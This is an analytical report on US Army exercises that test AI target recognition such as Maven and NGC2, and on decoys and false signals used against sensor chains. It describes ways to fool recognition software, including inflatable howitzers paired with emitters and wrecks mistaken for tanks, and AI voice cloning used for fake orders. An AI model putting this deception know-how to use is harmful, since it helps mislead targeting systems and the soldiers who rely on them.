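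These figures resemble a detection rate and do not include false reports, so nobody can calculate precision from them. They also don't measure how well analysts and Maven would do together. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks. Analysts who examine every image would identify 84. If they examine only what Maven has boxed, they would see 60 of the tanks and, at their usual error rate, confirm about 50. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because software tends to find the easier tanks, but it cannot exceed 60. Maven still has the advantage when there are far more images than analysts can examine, which is the situation the Pentagon built it for.

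Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers had struggled to measure accuracy partly because they had no baseline for human accuracy. The 84% figure is therefore useful, but it would be more useful with details about the pictures and how long the analysts had.

The other figures come from particular places:

| Place | What Manson reported | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, first deployment | More than half of detections wrong | Precision below 50% |
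| Philippines | Accuracy of 30% or lower | Not specified |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | Detection scores of 10% to 30% before retraining | Probably detection rate |

The software did badly in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, because its developers had trained it for deserts. In Ukraine it could not recognize tanks or objects in snow. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that corps staff who had gone to Europe to help run a targeting cell called companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to ask for better algorithms. The companies retrained the models, sometimes overnight, on satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. The scores began to recover, though Manson does not say what they reached.

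By then the corps had held at least four Scarlet Dragon exercises. These had evidently improved its procedures a lot, since it was soon passing Ukraine dozens of targets on some days. But the exercises had taken place largely in the American Southeast and had not prepared the algorithms for snow or Russian tanks. They probably had not prepared them for Russian decoys either.

The software in Ukraine also failed to distinguish working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. No one had arranged the wrecks to deceive it, but a wreck that a model labels as a working tank has the same effect as a decoy. An enemy who knew of this weakness could use wrecks instead of building decoys, either leaving them in place or towing them to where they were needed.

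During an American raid in Somalia, the software also picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts watching the video had seen. Manson told Hendrix that even skeptical supporters of Maven began to change their minds after this. The person may have been hiding from the soldiers on the ground and not from the drone overhead, and one success is not enough to estimate how many other people the software missed. Still, the case is some evidence against the idea that concealment works better against an algorithm than against human analysts.

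All these figures are fairly old for AI software. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Maven's performance had improved dramatically since Probasco's 2024 study, but it gave no new accuracy figure for recognizing targets. The most recent evidence concerns ships. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and its developers later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that the accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be." On drone boats with only one camera, a splash of seawater on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship, so smoke would presumably cause trouble too.

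### The exercises since 2023

The sixth Scarlet Dragon, in January and February 2023, took place in several states and included rockets fired in Utah and bombs dropped in North Carolina. It was classified, and DefenseScoop's reporter could not see the technology or the scenarios. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who by then commanded the corps, said the corps had exceeded expectations on 70% of its goals for the exercise and had either met expectations or failed on the other 30%. These percentages describe performance against the corps's goals and are not accuracy scores.

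Later exercises have focused more on sharing data and defending against drones. Scarlet Dragon 26-1 ran from December 1 to 11, 2025. BizFayetteville's *XVIII Airborne Corps concludes exercise Scarlet Dragon* (2025) describes the exercise's main aim as a single data layer connecting sensors, weapons and decision-makers. Artillery crews practiced driving a rocket launcher off a transport plane while receiving targets through Maven. Radars and air defense vehicles tracked Apache helicopters and drones and sent the data to corps headquarters. In April 2026, Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026) reported that soldiers at Fort Bragg were testing which route for bringing commercial data into military networks was most reliable.

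Before Scarlet Dragon 26-3, planned for September 2026, the corps tested sensors that detect drones. *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) reports that more than 50 companies attended a planning conference at Fort Bragg in August. Some had their sensors evaluated nearby against real drones, including one flown low and fast to make it hard to track, and the corps also prepared a swarm. A staff sergeant involved in the tests said that no single sensor could deal with every kind of drone. This is the closest that any published event in the series comes to a test against an uncooperative target. However, the drones were flown to evade the sensors, and the article does not mention false drones, false signals or Maven's recognition models. It also does not report how many drones each sensor detected.

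The public accounts of Scarlet Dragon, from the first event to the preparations for 26-3, mention practice targets, simulated targets and bad weather, but nobody assigned to hide vehicles from Maven or fool it with decoys. The corps may have tried this in private. The 2023 exercise was classified, and Probasco left out details of how the system works because US forces were using it. Still, the Department of War describes the series as a "minimum-risk environment" for new ideas, and a chief warrant officer involved in it said that it had no fixed timelines or deliverables. Those conditions help engineers try ideas quickly, but a test against deception needs more structure, because someone has to plan the deception, keep it secret from the operators and record what was really on the ground.

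The corps planned to take Scarlet Dragon to Japan in 2026 as part of Yama Sakura, an annual exercise with Japanese forces. Army Times describes Yama Sakura as a command post exercise, meaning that headquarters staffs practice mainly with simulated units. Maven's users would encounter decoys there only if the simulation's writers included them.

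## Experiments against a free-playing opposing force

Between 2024 and 2026 the Army turned Project Convergence from a set of demonstrations into a ten-day mock battle between a division and the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, Fort Irwin's resident opposing force. The 2026 battle allowed much more free play, meaning that the opposing force chose its own actions. The regiment could therefore have hidden vehicles and set out decoys, which nobody seems to have done at Scarlet Dragon, but public accounts don't show whether it did. They describe a lot of jamming, and of hiding by the visiting troops, but no case of anyone trying a decoy or a camouflage net against recognition software.

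### The system under test

The Army used most of these events to test Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a combination of software and network equipment. NGC2 replaces separate computer systems for jobs such as artillery, logistics and airspace with one shared pool of data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Its four layers are radio and satellite links, computing hardware, data, and the applications that soldiers use. More than 60 companies contribute to it, and Anduril, a defense technology firm, leads the data layer.

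Commanders mostly see NGC2 as a shared map. Major General Patrick Ellis, then leading the Army's work on command and control, wanted users to be able to click a dot on the map and see everything related to it. *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command, Control Goal* (Magnuson, 2025) gives the example of an enemy tank, where clicking the dot would bring up drone footage and other sensor data sorted by AI tools.

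The target reports that NGC2 carries don't have to come from recognition software. A scout can spot a tank on a screen and report it, or a company can plug in a model that reports tanks automatically. The network can work perfectly and still carry a false report, so a decoy that fools one drone crew could end up on every commander's map. The map might also help expose the decoy, because a suspicious analyst could click its dot and check the footage without calling the crew that took it.

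The Army now requires new equipment to connect to NGC2. In *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, Borgeson (2026) quotes David Meyer, who directs the office that identifies gaps in the Army's capabilities, as saying that the first question about a new sensor is now "does it talk to NGC2?" The Army presumably tests sensors' accuracy later, but it has published much less about the results.

### Capstones 4 and 5

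Capstone 4, one of the Army's recent Project Convergence events, ran from February 23 to March 20, 2024. The U.S. Army's *Transforming DOD* describes soldiers working with a ground robot and a small Ghost-X drone at Fort Irwin. Defense News' *The robots are coming* (2024) reports that senior leaders watched a demonstration of people and robots fighting together. In another part of the event, a Marine F-35 fighter found a target and passed it through an Air Force command node to an Army battery, which hit it with a missile. The American Legion (2024) reported that this happened "all in seconds." Like the 20-second claim of 2020, that report describes speed but gives no information about wrong targets.

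Capstone 5, in March and April 2025, had more than 6,000 participants and followed a continuous story in which an enemy had captured Fort Irwin and American and allied forces had to retake and then defend it. Lieutenant General David Hodne, one of the event's leaders, told reporters that the 2024 Capstone had divided capabilities among separate events, according to Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* (2025).

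An exercise can be scripted even when its episodes form a continuous story. *Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiments at NTC* (Enoch and Miller, 2025) describes three set episodes at Fort Irwin. In the first, the 82nd Airborne Division landed with British and Australian forces. In the second, the 1st Armored Division helped to break through the enemy's obstacles, and in the third it defended the captured ground. The third episode required the attackers to have won the first two. Soldiers playing the enemy may have had some freedom within each episode, but they could not have held Fort Irwin without disrupting the plan.

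Heininger (2025), in *'Really opened our eyes'*, calls NGC2's appearance at Capstone 5 a "proof of principle." Its equipment was on the vehicles of one armor battalion and at the headquarters above it. The soldiers she quotes liked how quickly the system passed information.

Capstone 5 also included aided target recognition on small drones. A drone took off by itself, flew to an area, searched it and sent the targets it detected to an app that soldiers already used. In *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, Lafontaine (2025) quotes a squad leader, Sergeant Brian Ward, calling the system "a game changer." Ward thought that the more targets it could detect, the better, especially if soldiers could choose which to pass on for a strike. Lafontaine writes for the Army laboratory that worked on the software and does not report its detection rate or precision.

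At the same event, scouts from Britain's Royal Yorkshire Regiment set up an observation post above a mock village while wearing a new ghillie suit, camouflage that helps a slow-moving or stationary soldier blend into the ground. American soldiers played the enemy, according to Forces News' *British soldiers overcome opposing force*. The scouts were therefore hiding from the opposing force, and the article does not mention any recognition software on the opposing side. Someone could easily have flown one of the American drones over a British scout and recorded whether the software found him, but if anyone did, they have not published the result.

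### A vendor's account of Ivy Sting 2

The 4th Infantry Division, based in Colorado, spent the next year preparing NGC2 for a much larger test. It began a series of exercises called Ivy Sting in September 2025 and held a larger exercise, Ivy Mass, in April and May 2026. By then, Ellis, the general who had helped shape NGC2, commanded the division that was testing it.

The most detailed public description of recognition software at any of these events is a vendor claim. It comes from an Anduril press release about Ivy Sting 2, published in November 2025 and reprinted as ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2*. According to Anduril, the process went as follows:

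1. A Ghost-X drone sent live video over the network.
2. AI models from another company, Striveworks, detected "enemy T-72 tanks" in the video and classified them.
3. A Striveworks application used that output to designate the tank as hostile.
4. Soldiers reviewed the information and decided whether to strike.
5. After artillery rounds landed, the same AI models compared images from before and after to verify the hit.

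Anduril wrote that this reduced the burden on operators and shortened the time between detection and decision. It gave no figures for accuracy or time saved. It also did not mention decoys or camouflage, or specify whether the T-72s were real tanks or mock-ups. Since artillery was firing at them, they must have been empty, so no crew was trying to hide or escape.

Using the same models to check the damage is risky because a model that has mistaken a dummy for a tank may well count the collapsed dummy as a destroyed tank. The soldiers who reviewed the video were the main protection against this error, but Anduril did not report how often they rejected a target.

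According to the press release, soldiers trained and deployed the models themselves, working with the companies. The division may therefore be able to update the models quickly, as the companies did at Scarlet Dragon.

### Ivy Mass

At Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division did much of the hiding. A reporter who visited the division for DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* found armored vehicles under green nets that were hard to tell from the surrounding juniper trees. The division had fought from three large command posts a year earlier, but now it spread its staff across many small sites and vehicles that stayed in touch by chat and video.

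The division also practiced emission control. Ellis's vehicle could switch between types of network and use whichever was most common nearby, so that its transmissions looked like everyone else's. Soldiers called this "hiding in the spectrum," and Ellis said an enemy would be looking for "a needle in a stack of needles." The enemy could still detect the signal, but the aim was to keep them from identifying it as a general's headquarters.

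DefenseScoop gives no evidence that this worked against a capable enemy. Its reporter saw only one opposing drone in two days and could not establish how many there were. The electronic warfare specialists also lacked some of the equipment they needed to see their own side's transmissions as an enemy would, so they could not properly check how well their side was hidden. The targets belonged to the friendly side, as in the training rotations where visiting units hide from the opposing force or deceive its sensors. DefenseScoop does not mention the enemy using recognition software.

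Army engineers attacked the division's network in a more controlled way, by installing a small device in the cable of a vehicle's communications system. The device could imitate the effect of jamming without transmitting anything, so it didn't disrupt civilian networks, and the engineers could repeat the same interference as often as they wanted. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) reports that messages up the chain of command about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. One of the division's specialists told DefenseScoop that soldiers faced "real jamming," so there may have been ordinary jammers as well.

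The cable device is a good model for testing deception because the engineers knew exactly what they had done to the network and could compare it with how the soldiers responded. A team could test recognition software the same way by placing dummy vehicles at recorded positions, but no account of Ivy Mass mentions a team doing this.

### Capstone 6: a division against Blackhorse

Capstone 6 ran from July 20 to 29, 2026, at Fort Irwin. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports a temperature of up to 50.5°C (123°F). Before the exercise, Janes reported that the U.S. Army planned a "division-scale force-on-force" test of NGC2, in which two live forces would fight each other.

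Blackhorse, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, played the enemy. Colonel Shaun Conlin, who helped coordinate the event, told Borgeson that the Army was allowing "a lot more 'free play'" because its earlier experiments had been "strictly controlled." Conlin thought tight control helped in developing a system step by step but did not always show whether the system could withstand combat. Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British reconnaissance brigade, said an enemy free to act made the event more demanding than a scripted simulation.

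The Blackhorse regiment most likely chose its own tactics within a campaign that others had outlined. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who directed the event, told reporters that "we began to turn the dials up" as the division moved from west to east, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), so the organizers controlled at least some of the difficulty. Several Army staffs also worked with the regiment to coordinate its live fight with that of a larger, simulated enemy.

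*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the 4th Infantry Division, its allied units and Blackhorse were live. A team of more than 100 people simulated the divisions fighting alongside the 4th, the equipment of the corps above it and additional enemy forces. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the team, said the simulation mainly produced messages that imitated the traffic of real units, and that the team could increase the number of messages as needed.

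Only the live opposing force could test an AI model that looks for vehicles in drone video, because a simulated tank has no shape or heat for a camera to detect. If a simulated tank reaches the network as a message, it has in effect already been found and identified. The simulated forces could still overload the network or confuse a planner.

Even Blackhorse's vehicles may have been poorly suited to testing a model. A platoon leader told a reporter that his soldiers had knocked out several enemy Strykers, which are American armored vehicles. The 4th Infantry Division also has a Stryker brigade, so a model could not have told friend from enemy by vehicle type unless the Army had altered the enemy's Strykers.

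Force-on-force fighting also cannot test part of what Anduril described at Ivy Sting 2, the use of software to confirm a hit by comparing pictures, because simulated fire leaves the vehicle intact. To test the whole chain from detection to damage assessment, the Army needs both live-fire events with empty targets and force-on-force events with crews.

### What soldiers told DefenseScoop

DefenseScoop's reporter spent four days at Capstone 6 and interviewed scouts who were using several new armed drones. On the first day, First Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair, the platoon leader who described the Strykers, was down to one Bradley fighting vehicle and a few soldiers on foot. His team hid and used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles.

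According to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, the soldiers identified targets themselves from what they could see in ordinary or thermal video, and they decided which ones were worth a strike. Some drones could follow a target automatically, but following an object is different from recognizing it. Blackhorse would have had to fool a person looking at a small picture, so even a well-documented success would have revealed little about AI.

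None of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were connected to NGC2. Some said they were not, and others did not know. Anduril told DefenseScoop that its Bolt-M attack drone was connected. Both accounts could be true, since a soldier flying a drone might not notice where its data went. But operators who did not know about a connection were probably not getting much help from it in checking a target against other sensors.

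Anduril also said that the military required a person to take part in each "AI-enabled decision" the Bolt-M made, which suggests the drone had some AI functions, though the company did not describe them. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew the Bolt-M, described identification as being able to say what he saw on the screen, and he wanted better optics for it. The drone can strike only once, and he also worried about wasting it on a few soldiers and then meeting an armored vehicle. A decoy vehicle would exploit that concern, because a soldier saving his only drone for armor will be tempted by anything that looks like armor.

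Other equipment may have used recognition software. Hürriyet Daily News describes an ALTIUS-600 drone that searched for possible targets before someone directed it toward one, but does not specify whether software or an operator did the searching. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* reports that troops found some of NGC2's AI-backed applications useful, but does not identify any that recognized targets.

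#### Jamming, heat and short training

Soldiers said that the opposing force's jammers made the drones' video "wonky" until the drones flew above the jammers' reach. The regiment that plays the opposing force is known for its jamming, which Breaking Defense has described as real even though the bullets are simulated. But a larger Shadow drone kept its connection when the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies.

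Jamming can also make deception easier. When a drone climbs to escape a jammer, vehicles take up fewer pixels in its video, so people and models have less detail to work with. A decoy that would look fake from 100 meters might look real from 400. An opposing force that combined jammers with decoys could therefore make each more effective, and a test that used only one of them would not show this.

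Heat had a similar effect. Bennett said the Bolt-M overheated if it stayed in the air too long, so he had to keep it moving while he searched. That left less time to examine anything suspicious. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Ridges and competing radio signals interrupted connections, and the scouts could fly only during short periods because they shared the airspace with the rest of the division.

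The soldiers also had little practice with the drones. A spokesman for Teledyne, which makes one of them, said the company had "very little time" to train the operators. Teledyne has an interest in blaming inexperience, but DefenseScoop's reporter also saw that soldiers were still learning to use the equipment. The division kept vendors out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help, whereas at Scarlet Dragon company engineers sat beside the operators. Keeping them out made Capstone 6 more realistic and closer to what the Pentagon expects of an operational test, but it also made it harder to tell whether the drone or its operator caused a failure.

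#### Deception by Blackhorse

The public accounts of Capstone 6 do not describe Blackhorse using decoys, camouflage or emission control against the division's sensors. LeClair's platoon, which was on the visiting side, put sunshades over its Bradleys to thwart enemy drones, a method borrowed from the war in Ukraine. American forces at sea off southern California also tested an emitter that disrupts satellite navigation. Such disruption makes guided weapons less accurate (Paw, 2026, *Project Convergence Capstone 6 experiments with Hammer of the Gods*), but it would not make a decoy tank look real.

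Blackhorse may have used deception anyway. It could choose its own tactics, so it probably made some effort to hide. Interviews during the battle would be a poor way to find out, because only someone who knew where Blackhorse had put everything could have told the reporter what the scouts got wrong.

### "Ready to scale"

On July 29, the last day of Capstone 6, the Army announced that NGC2 was "ready to scale" to more units. Ellis was more cautious, calling the system "functional but not optimized" in the Army statement that reported the announcement and telling DefenseScoop that it was "ready, but not done." In August the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which independently evaluates new equipment, told DefenseScoop that the Army was still working on the results and had nothing to share yet.

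The Army therefore announced its decision before its testers had finished their analysis. It had some justification, because the division had been using NGC2 for ten months, evaluators had collected data throughout, and senior officers had just watched it run for ten days. A decision to distribute radios, servers and a map also does not depend on how well a model recognizes tanks. Ellis told Axios that the shared map, which showed where friendly soldiers were and "where we perceived the enemy to be," worked especially well. General Christopher LaNeve, one of the Army's most senior officers, said the Army would abandon parts that did not perform as advertised.

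"Ready to scale" is not evidence that the Army's AI can cope with deception. The test command focused its evaluation on NGC2 and combined soldiers' comments with technical data from the systems, such as network measurements. This approach works well for finding faulty applications but could easily miss a successful decoy, because soldiers who have been fooled don't know there is a problem to report. In *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, Lee (2026) reports an officer involved in the event as saying that it let the Army evaluate how quickly data moved and how that helped commanders. Lee does not mention any measure of whether the data was correct.

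News since then has been about deliveries and contracts. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in September that the corps was getting the communications and computing layers first, and that I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, would start receiving software for the full system in October. In October the Army awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to build NGC2 applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). As of early December 2026, the Army does not appear to have published test results from Capstone 6.

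The Army has not disclosed which recognition models ran during the battle, if any, or which sensors fed them. It also has not published how many of Blackhorse's vehicles the division found, how many of the division's strikes hit empty ground, or whether Blackhorse set out decoys. The Army may already hold much of the data needed to calculate these figures. Borgeson (2026), in *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, mentions that the opposing force used "advanced instrumentation," which at a training center usually includes devices that record each vehicle's position. Analysts could compare those positions with the enemy positions on the division's map, hour by hour, and calculate a detection rate for the live vehicles. To count the false reports caused by decoys, they would also need Blackhorse's record of where it had placed any decoys.

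## Training rotations: decoys and false signals against the opposing force's sensors

The most detailed public accounts of deception in American exercises come from ordinary training rotations. In most of them, the visiting unit deceived the opposing force. The accounts describe the opposing force's sensor-to-shooter chain as people using radio direction finders and drones, and none mentions recognition software on that side. They are good evidence of how false signals and decoys beat a chain of sensors, but any conclusions about AI have to be inferred.

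### How Blackhorse finds a command post

Blackhorse, the opposing force at Fort Irwin, has two listening systems for finding a visiting unit's command post, according to Dolan. One detects transmissions from satellite-based communications, and the other intercepts and locates FM radios. The regiment has a large Gray Eagle drone to confirm what the systems find. A targeting cell then processes the position and passes it to the artillery, which fires simulated rounds. A smaller drone may later check the damage.

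Many Army vehicles carry a digital map that keeps sending the vehicle's position over the network. According to Dolan, an enemy can detect these transmissions, though soldiers commonly assume they are too weak. Because a command post's signals stay in one place, analysts can also easily recognize that they come from a command post.

Dolan suggests ways to interfere at each step. A special cable lets a false command post relay the real one's radio traffic, so the enemy hears genuine messages coming from the wrong place while the real post transmits at low power. Dolan also suggests keeping drones and scouts from inspecting the false post by placing air defenses along the drones' likely route and blocking the paths scouts would use. The enemy may then fire without confirmation, because a heavily defended site looks valuable. Requiring a second sensor to confirm each target protects against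 decoys only if the commander still holds fire when that sensor doesn't come back.

Dolan, who trains visiting units at Fort Irwin, called these solutions "unexercised" in July 2025. False command posts were therefore probably uncommon there, although at least one brigade had used one successfully the year before.

### A recorded command post at Fort Irwin, 2024

That unit was the 1st Armored Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division. According to DefenseScoop's *Army unit to mature electromagnetic deception tools*, its soldiers recorded the electronic emissions of their own command posts. During the battle, they played the recordings at sites where they expected Blackhorse to look for a command post, and put the real ones elsewhere. Defense One's *How a US armor brigade is applying lessons from Ukraine* (2024) adds that the brigade rigged an old satellite dish to emit like a command post.

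Blackhorse attacked the false post and gave away its own position. Colonel Jim Armstrong, the brigade's commander, told reporters that enemy fire or contact never forced the real command post to move. Good hiding may partly explain this, since Armstrong did not say how close Blackhorse came to finding the real post.

It is also unclear whether the Gray Eagle flew over the false post before the attack. A division spokesperson said in 2025 that the decoy had both physical and electronic parts, and that the division had designed it to imitate a command post in as many ways as possible. If the 2024 version also had a physical part, it may have fooled the drone's operators. If it was only a dish playing recordings, either Blackhorse attacked without checking the site with the drone or its analysts misread what they saw. An army that wanted to prevent a repeat would need to know which happened,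 because better image analysis would not help a force that hadn't used the drone.

A recording is convincing because it reproduces the details of the original signals. Its likely weakness is that it doesn't respond to events. A real headquarters presumably gets busier when its troops come under attack, but a recording doesn't change. Someone who listened for long enough might notice this, but DefenseScoop does not report that Blackhorse did.

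### Thirty-dollar computers in Louisiana, 2024

In August 2024 the 2nd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division brought 250 electronic decoys to its rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, according to Defense News' *How in house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024). Each decoy was a Raspberry Pi, a bare circuit-board computer that cost about $30. The soldiers programmed the computers to broadcast device names such as "command post laptop" and "Garmin smartwatch," and flew them on small drones.

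The resident opposing force, an infantry battalion known as Geronimo, used homemade sensors to scan for this kind of signal. Colonel James Stultz, who commanded the visiting brigade, said that in one early fight "the enemy spent 50% of their artillery against the dirt." The decoys were in the opposite direction from the real command post. Firing also revealed the positions of Geronimo's guns.

Accounts of that fight differ slightly. DefenseScoop's *Army puts its 'transforming in contact' concept to biggest test yet* places the 50% figure in a defensive operation, in which the unit had two possible routes and put out about 50 decoys. The captain who led the brigade's reconnaissance company described wasted artillery during the opening assault. These may be the same event or separate ones. In every account, the 50% figure covers a single episode, not the whole rotation.

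DefenseScoop's *Cheap electronic decoys providing Army units more flexibility and options on battlefield* (2024) explains how the brigade combined decoys with emission control. While one battalion moved without transmitting, the decoys imitated the signals of a battalion and a company headquarters so that Geronimo would think two battalions were in the area. Radio silence alone might have made Geronimo search harder for the missing battalion, but the decoys gave its analysts the signals they expected and less reason to keep looking.

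The brigade's main command post was also small, with about eight people instead of the 30 or so in earlier rotations. Its antennas stood well away from it, and the post itself emitted almost nothing. Geronimo could not tell whether it was a brigade headquarters or a smaller, less valuable target.

An enemy drone still locked onto the brigade's Humvee-based command post during the first week. The soldiers used the command post as bait to try to lure the drone into an area covered by their counter-drone equipment. They failed to trap it but shook it off and escaped a strike. Defense News doesn't explain how the drone found the command post, but a nearly silent vehicle can still be visible to a camera.

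The brigade got the idea for the decoys partly from Geronimo, the opposing force, which was then deceived by a technique it already knew. An analyst can know that decoys exist and still be unable to tell which of 50 signals is false. The brigade was careful not to overuse the decoys, because too many apparent command posts would have made the deception obvious.

### Inflatable howitzers in Germany, 2025

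In January 2025, the 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division placed radio emitters next to inflatable howitzers at Hohenfels and hid its real guns some distance away. The brigade's commander, Colonel Josh Glonek, described the deception in TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*. The emitters produced a signal that the brigade knew the opposing force was searching for. The opposing force detected the signal, sent a drone or a scout to check, and received a report of artillery.

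The opposing force fired at the decoys three times during the rotation, as the brigade wanted. The brigade's radars were in position to detect the incoming rounds and trace them back to the guns, which the brigade then destroyed with simulated return fire. TWZ does not report how many guns the opposing force lost.

The brigade was using its decoys as bait, so their value depended on how much the opposing force revealed by shooting at them. A faster sensor-to-shooter chain can therefore hurt the force that uses it as well as help it. If software had shortened the opposing force's time from detection to firing but still classified the inflatable guns as real, the brigade could have found the opposing force's artillery sooner.

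### Why a signal was enough in Louisiana but not in Germany

DefenseScoop attributes the difference to the opposing forces' habits. Geronimo would detect a signal and fire at it, so a $30 computer was enough to deceive it. The opposing force at Hohenfels typically wanted someone to see the target before firing, so the 10th Mountain brigade also had to provide something visible. This cross-cueing made deception more expensive and laborious but did not prevent it.

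Geronimo had a reason to fire without first confirming its targets. An Army guide quoted by DefenseScoop estimates that in recent wars artillery has landed on the source of a signal eight minutes after the signal was identified. Breaking Defense describes new command posts that soldiers are supposed to be able to take down in 15 minutes. An enemy who fires at once can hit such a post before it leaves, but taking ten minutes to get a drone overhead first may mean the strike comes too late. Cheap decoys are effective against an enemy who skips that check to save time.

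Checking one sensor's detections against another's failed at Hohenfels because the brigade had arranged for both sensors to make the same mistake. The table shows the earlier example, in which two sensors each accept 80% of real howitzers and 50% of decoys, for a field with 100 of each. The calculation treats the sensors' errors on real howitzers as independent.

| Rule for firing | Howitzers accepted | Decoys accepted | Precision |
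|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Both must agree, and decoys fool each sensor independently | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Both must agree, and any decoy that fools one also fools the other | 64 | 50 | 56% |

In the last row, confirmation makes the result worse, because it rejects some real howitzers and none of the decoys that the first sensor accepted. The numbers are invented and the last row is an extreme case, but a well-built decoy pushes the result in that direction. Human expectations probably do too, since a drone operator who has just heard that there is artillery in a field expects to see it.

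In Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026), Turner Shaw describes a less successful case from Alaska, where he commands a cavalry troop. The troop knew its American opponents liked to use radio detection to direct their drones. It set up "ghost radios" in empty areas, put heated tents beside them and made false snowmobile trails around the tents. The opposing force detected the signals and sent a drone, whose operator saw heat and tracks. The opposing force then "occasionally" launched attack drones at an empty tent, kilometers from the real troops.

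Shaw doesn't explain why it happened only occasionally. Some operators may have spotted the fake, or their commanders may have believed it was real but decided that one tent was not worth an attack drone. Even when no attack followed, the decoy had occupied a reconnaissance drone that could have been searching for the troop.

Decoys can also work after the enemy discovers them. Shaw's troop laid dummy anti-tank mines during an exercise in Finland, where a Finnish force with tanks played the enemy. The lead tanks halted, which made them easy targets. After clearing the fake mines, the Finns advanced less cautiously and drove into minefields that the exercise counted as real. Similarly, analysts in a targeting cell who have rejected a dozen inflatable howitzers may start to reject real ones, and the detection rate would then fall along with the precision.

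False signals alone should become less effective as drones become cheaper to send. White reported that the number of drones in a rotation at Hohenfels has risen roughly fivefold, so the opposing force may now be able to check far more signals than it could in early 2025. The 101st also learned from its own deception. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that when the division detects a signal, it can use a drone, further signal collection, or "AI and human analysis" to verify the target before shooting. This was a statement of intent, and the spokesperson gave no example of the AI exposing a decoy.

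### Successes without a count of failures

Nearly all of these results come from officers whose own units did the deceiving. The three brigades at Fort Irwin, in Louisiana and at Hohenfels were taking part in "transforming in contact," an Army program that gives selected units new equipment to experiment with. Army leaders were keen to show reporters that the program worked, so they were more likely to mention a decoy that drew heavy fire than one that drew none.

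None of the commanders said how many decoys failed. Glonek's three firings come closest to a count, but there is no figure for how many decoys the brigade set out or how often a scout saw an inflatable gun and moved on. Stultz's 50% comes without a number of rounds, and it would be much stronger evidence if Geronimo hit empty ground in thirty of sixty missions than in three of six.

The basic claims are still believable. When an opposing force fires its artillery at an empty field, the center's observers see it, so a commander would be foolish to invent the story. At least one similar case also has outside support. Shaw's brigade in the Pacific built a false command post out of physical decoys and emitters, and gave the Wi-Fi devices at the real one misleading names. A team from the Army's space and missile defense school later confirmed that it had found the false post and was ready to jam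 it, a rare case of evidence from the people who were fooled. The real post went unobserved.

Shaw has taken part in 35 rotations and writes that the Army has no formal process for measuring whether small-unit deceptions work or for recording them. Shaw wants every after-action review to cover deception. If the reviews listed each decoy, whether the opposing force detected it and how the force responded, the Army would soon have the failure rates that the commanders left out.

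### If software had done the sensing

Recognition software might have done better or worse than the people in these rotations, depending on the decoy. The Raspberry Pi decoys broadcast false device names as text, so a program that searched for headquarters by name would have picked up the same false names that Geronimo's soldiers did and mapped them faster. But a program could also check details that a busy soldier might miss, such as a "command post laptop" that appeared suddenly and moved at the speed of a drone.

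The inflatable howitzers seem harder for software to reject. At the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2020, an inflatable tank passed as a real one in satellite images, though that is weak evidence of how a current model would perform on close-up drone video. A developer who expected inflatables could add images of them to the training data under their own label.

Much would also depend on how the software combined its sources. A program that treated the radio signal and the drone picture as independent evidence would assign higher confidence to a target when the two agreed, and the 10th Mountain brigade had built its decoys to produce that agreement. A better check would use evidence that the deceiver had not staged. Radar tracks of shells coming from a howitzer's position, for example, would be good evidence that the gun was real.

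### Deception by the opposing force

Blackhorse has used AI to deceive visiting soldiers. Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* reports that the regiment trains voice-generating software on online videos of visiting commanders' speeches and ceremonies, then uses the cloned voices to give their soldiers fake orders. It also produces written orders and memes with AI. Colonel Kevin Black, who commanded the regiment, said the regiment had "tested it successfully," but did not say how many soldiers obeyed a fake order or how the visitors recognized the orders that didn't fool them.

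Jamming may make the fake voices more convincing. When Blackhorse jams a visiting unit's network, the unit can lose its digital map and fall back on text chat or radio calls. Soldiers on a poor radio link are less likely to notice that something is wrong with their commander's voice, and they can't check the order against the map. Breaking Defense does not say whether the regiment times its fakes to coincide with jamming.

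The regiment also finds the frequencies that visitors use for their drones and watches the video. When inexperienced operators leave their own coordinates on the screen, the regiment aims a simulated strike at the operators. A force with the same access could also check whether its own vehicles show up in the video and fix camouflage nets that aren't working.

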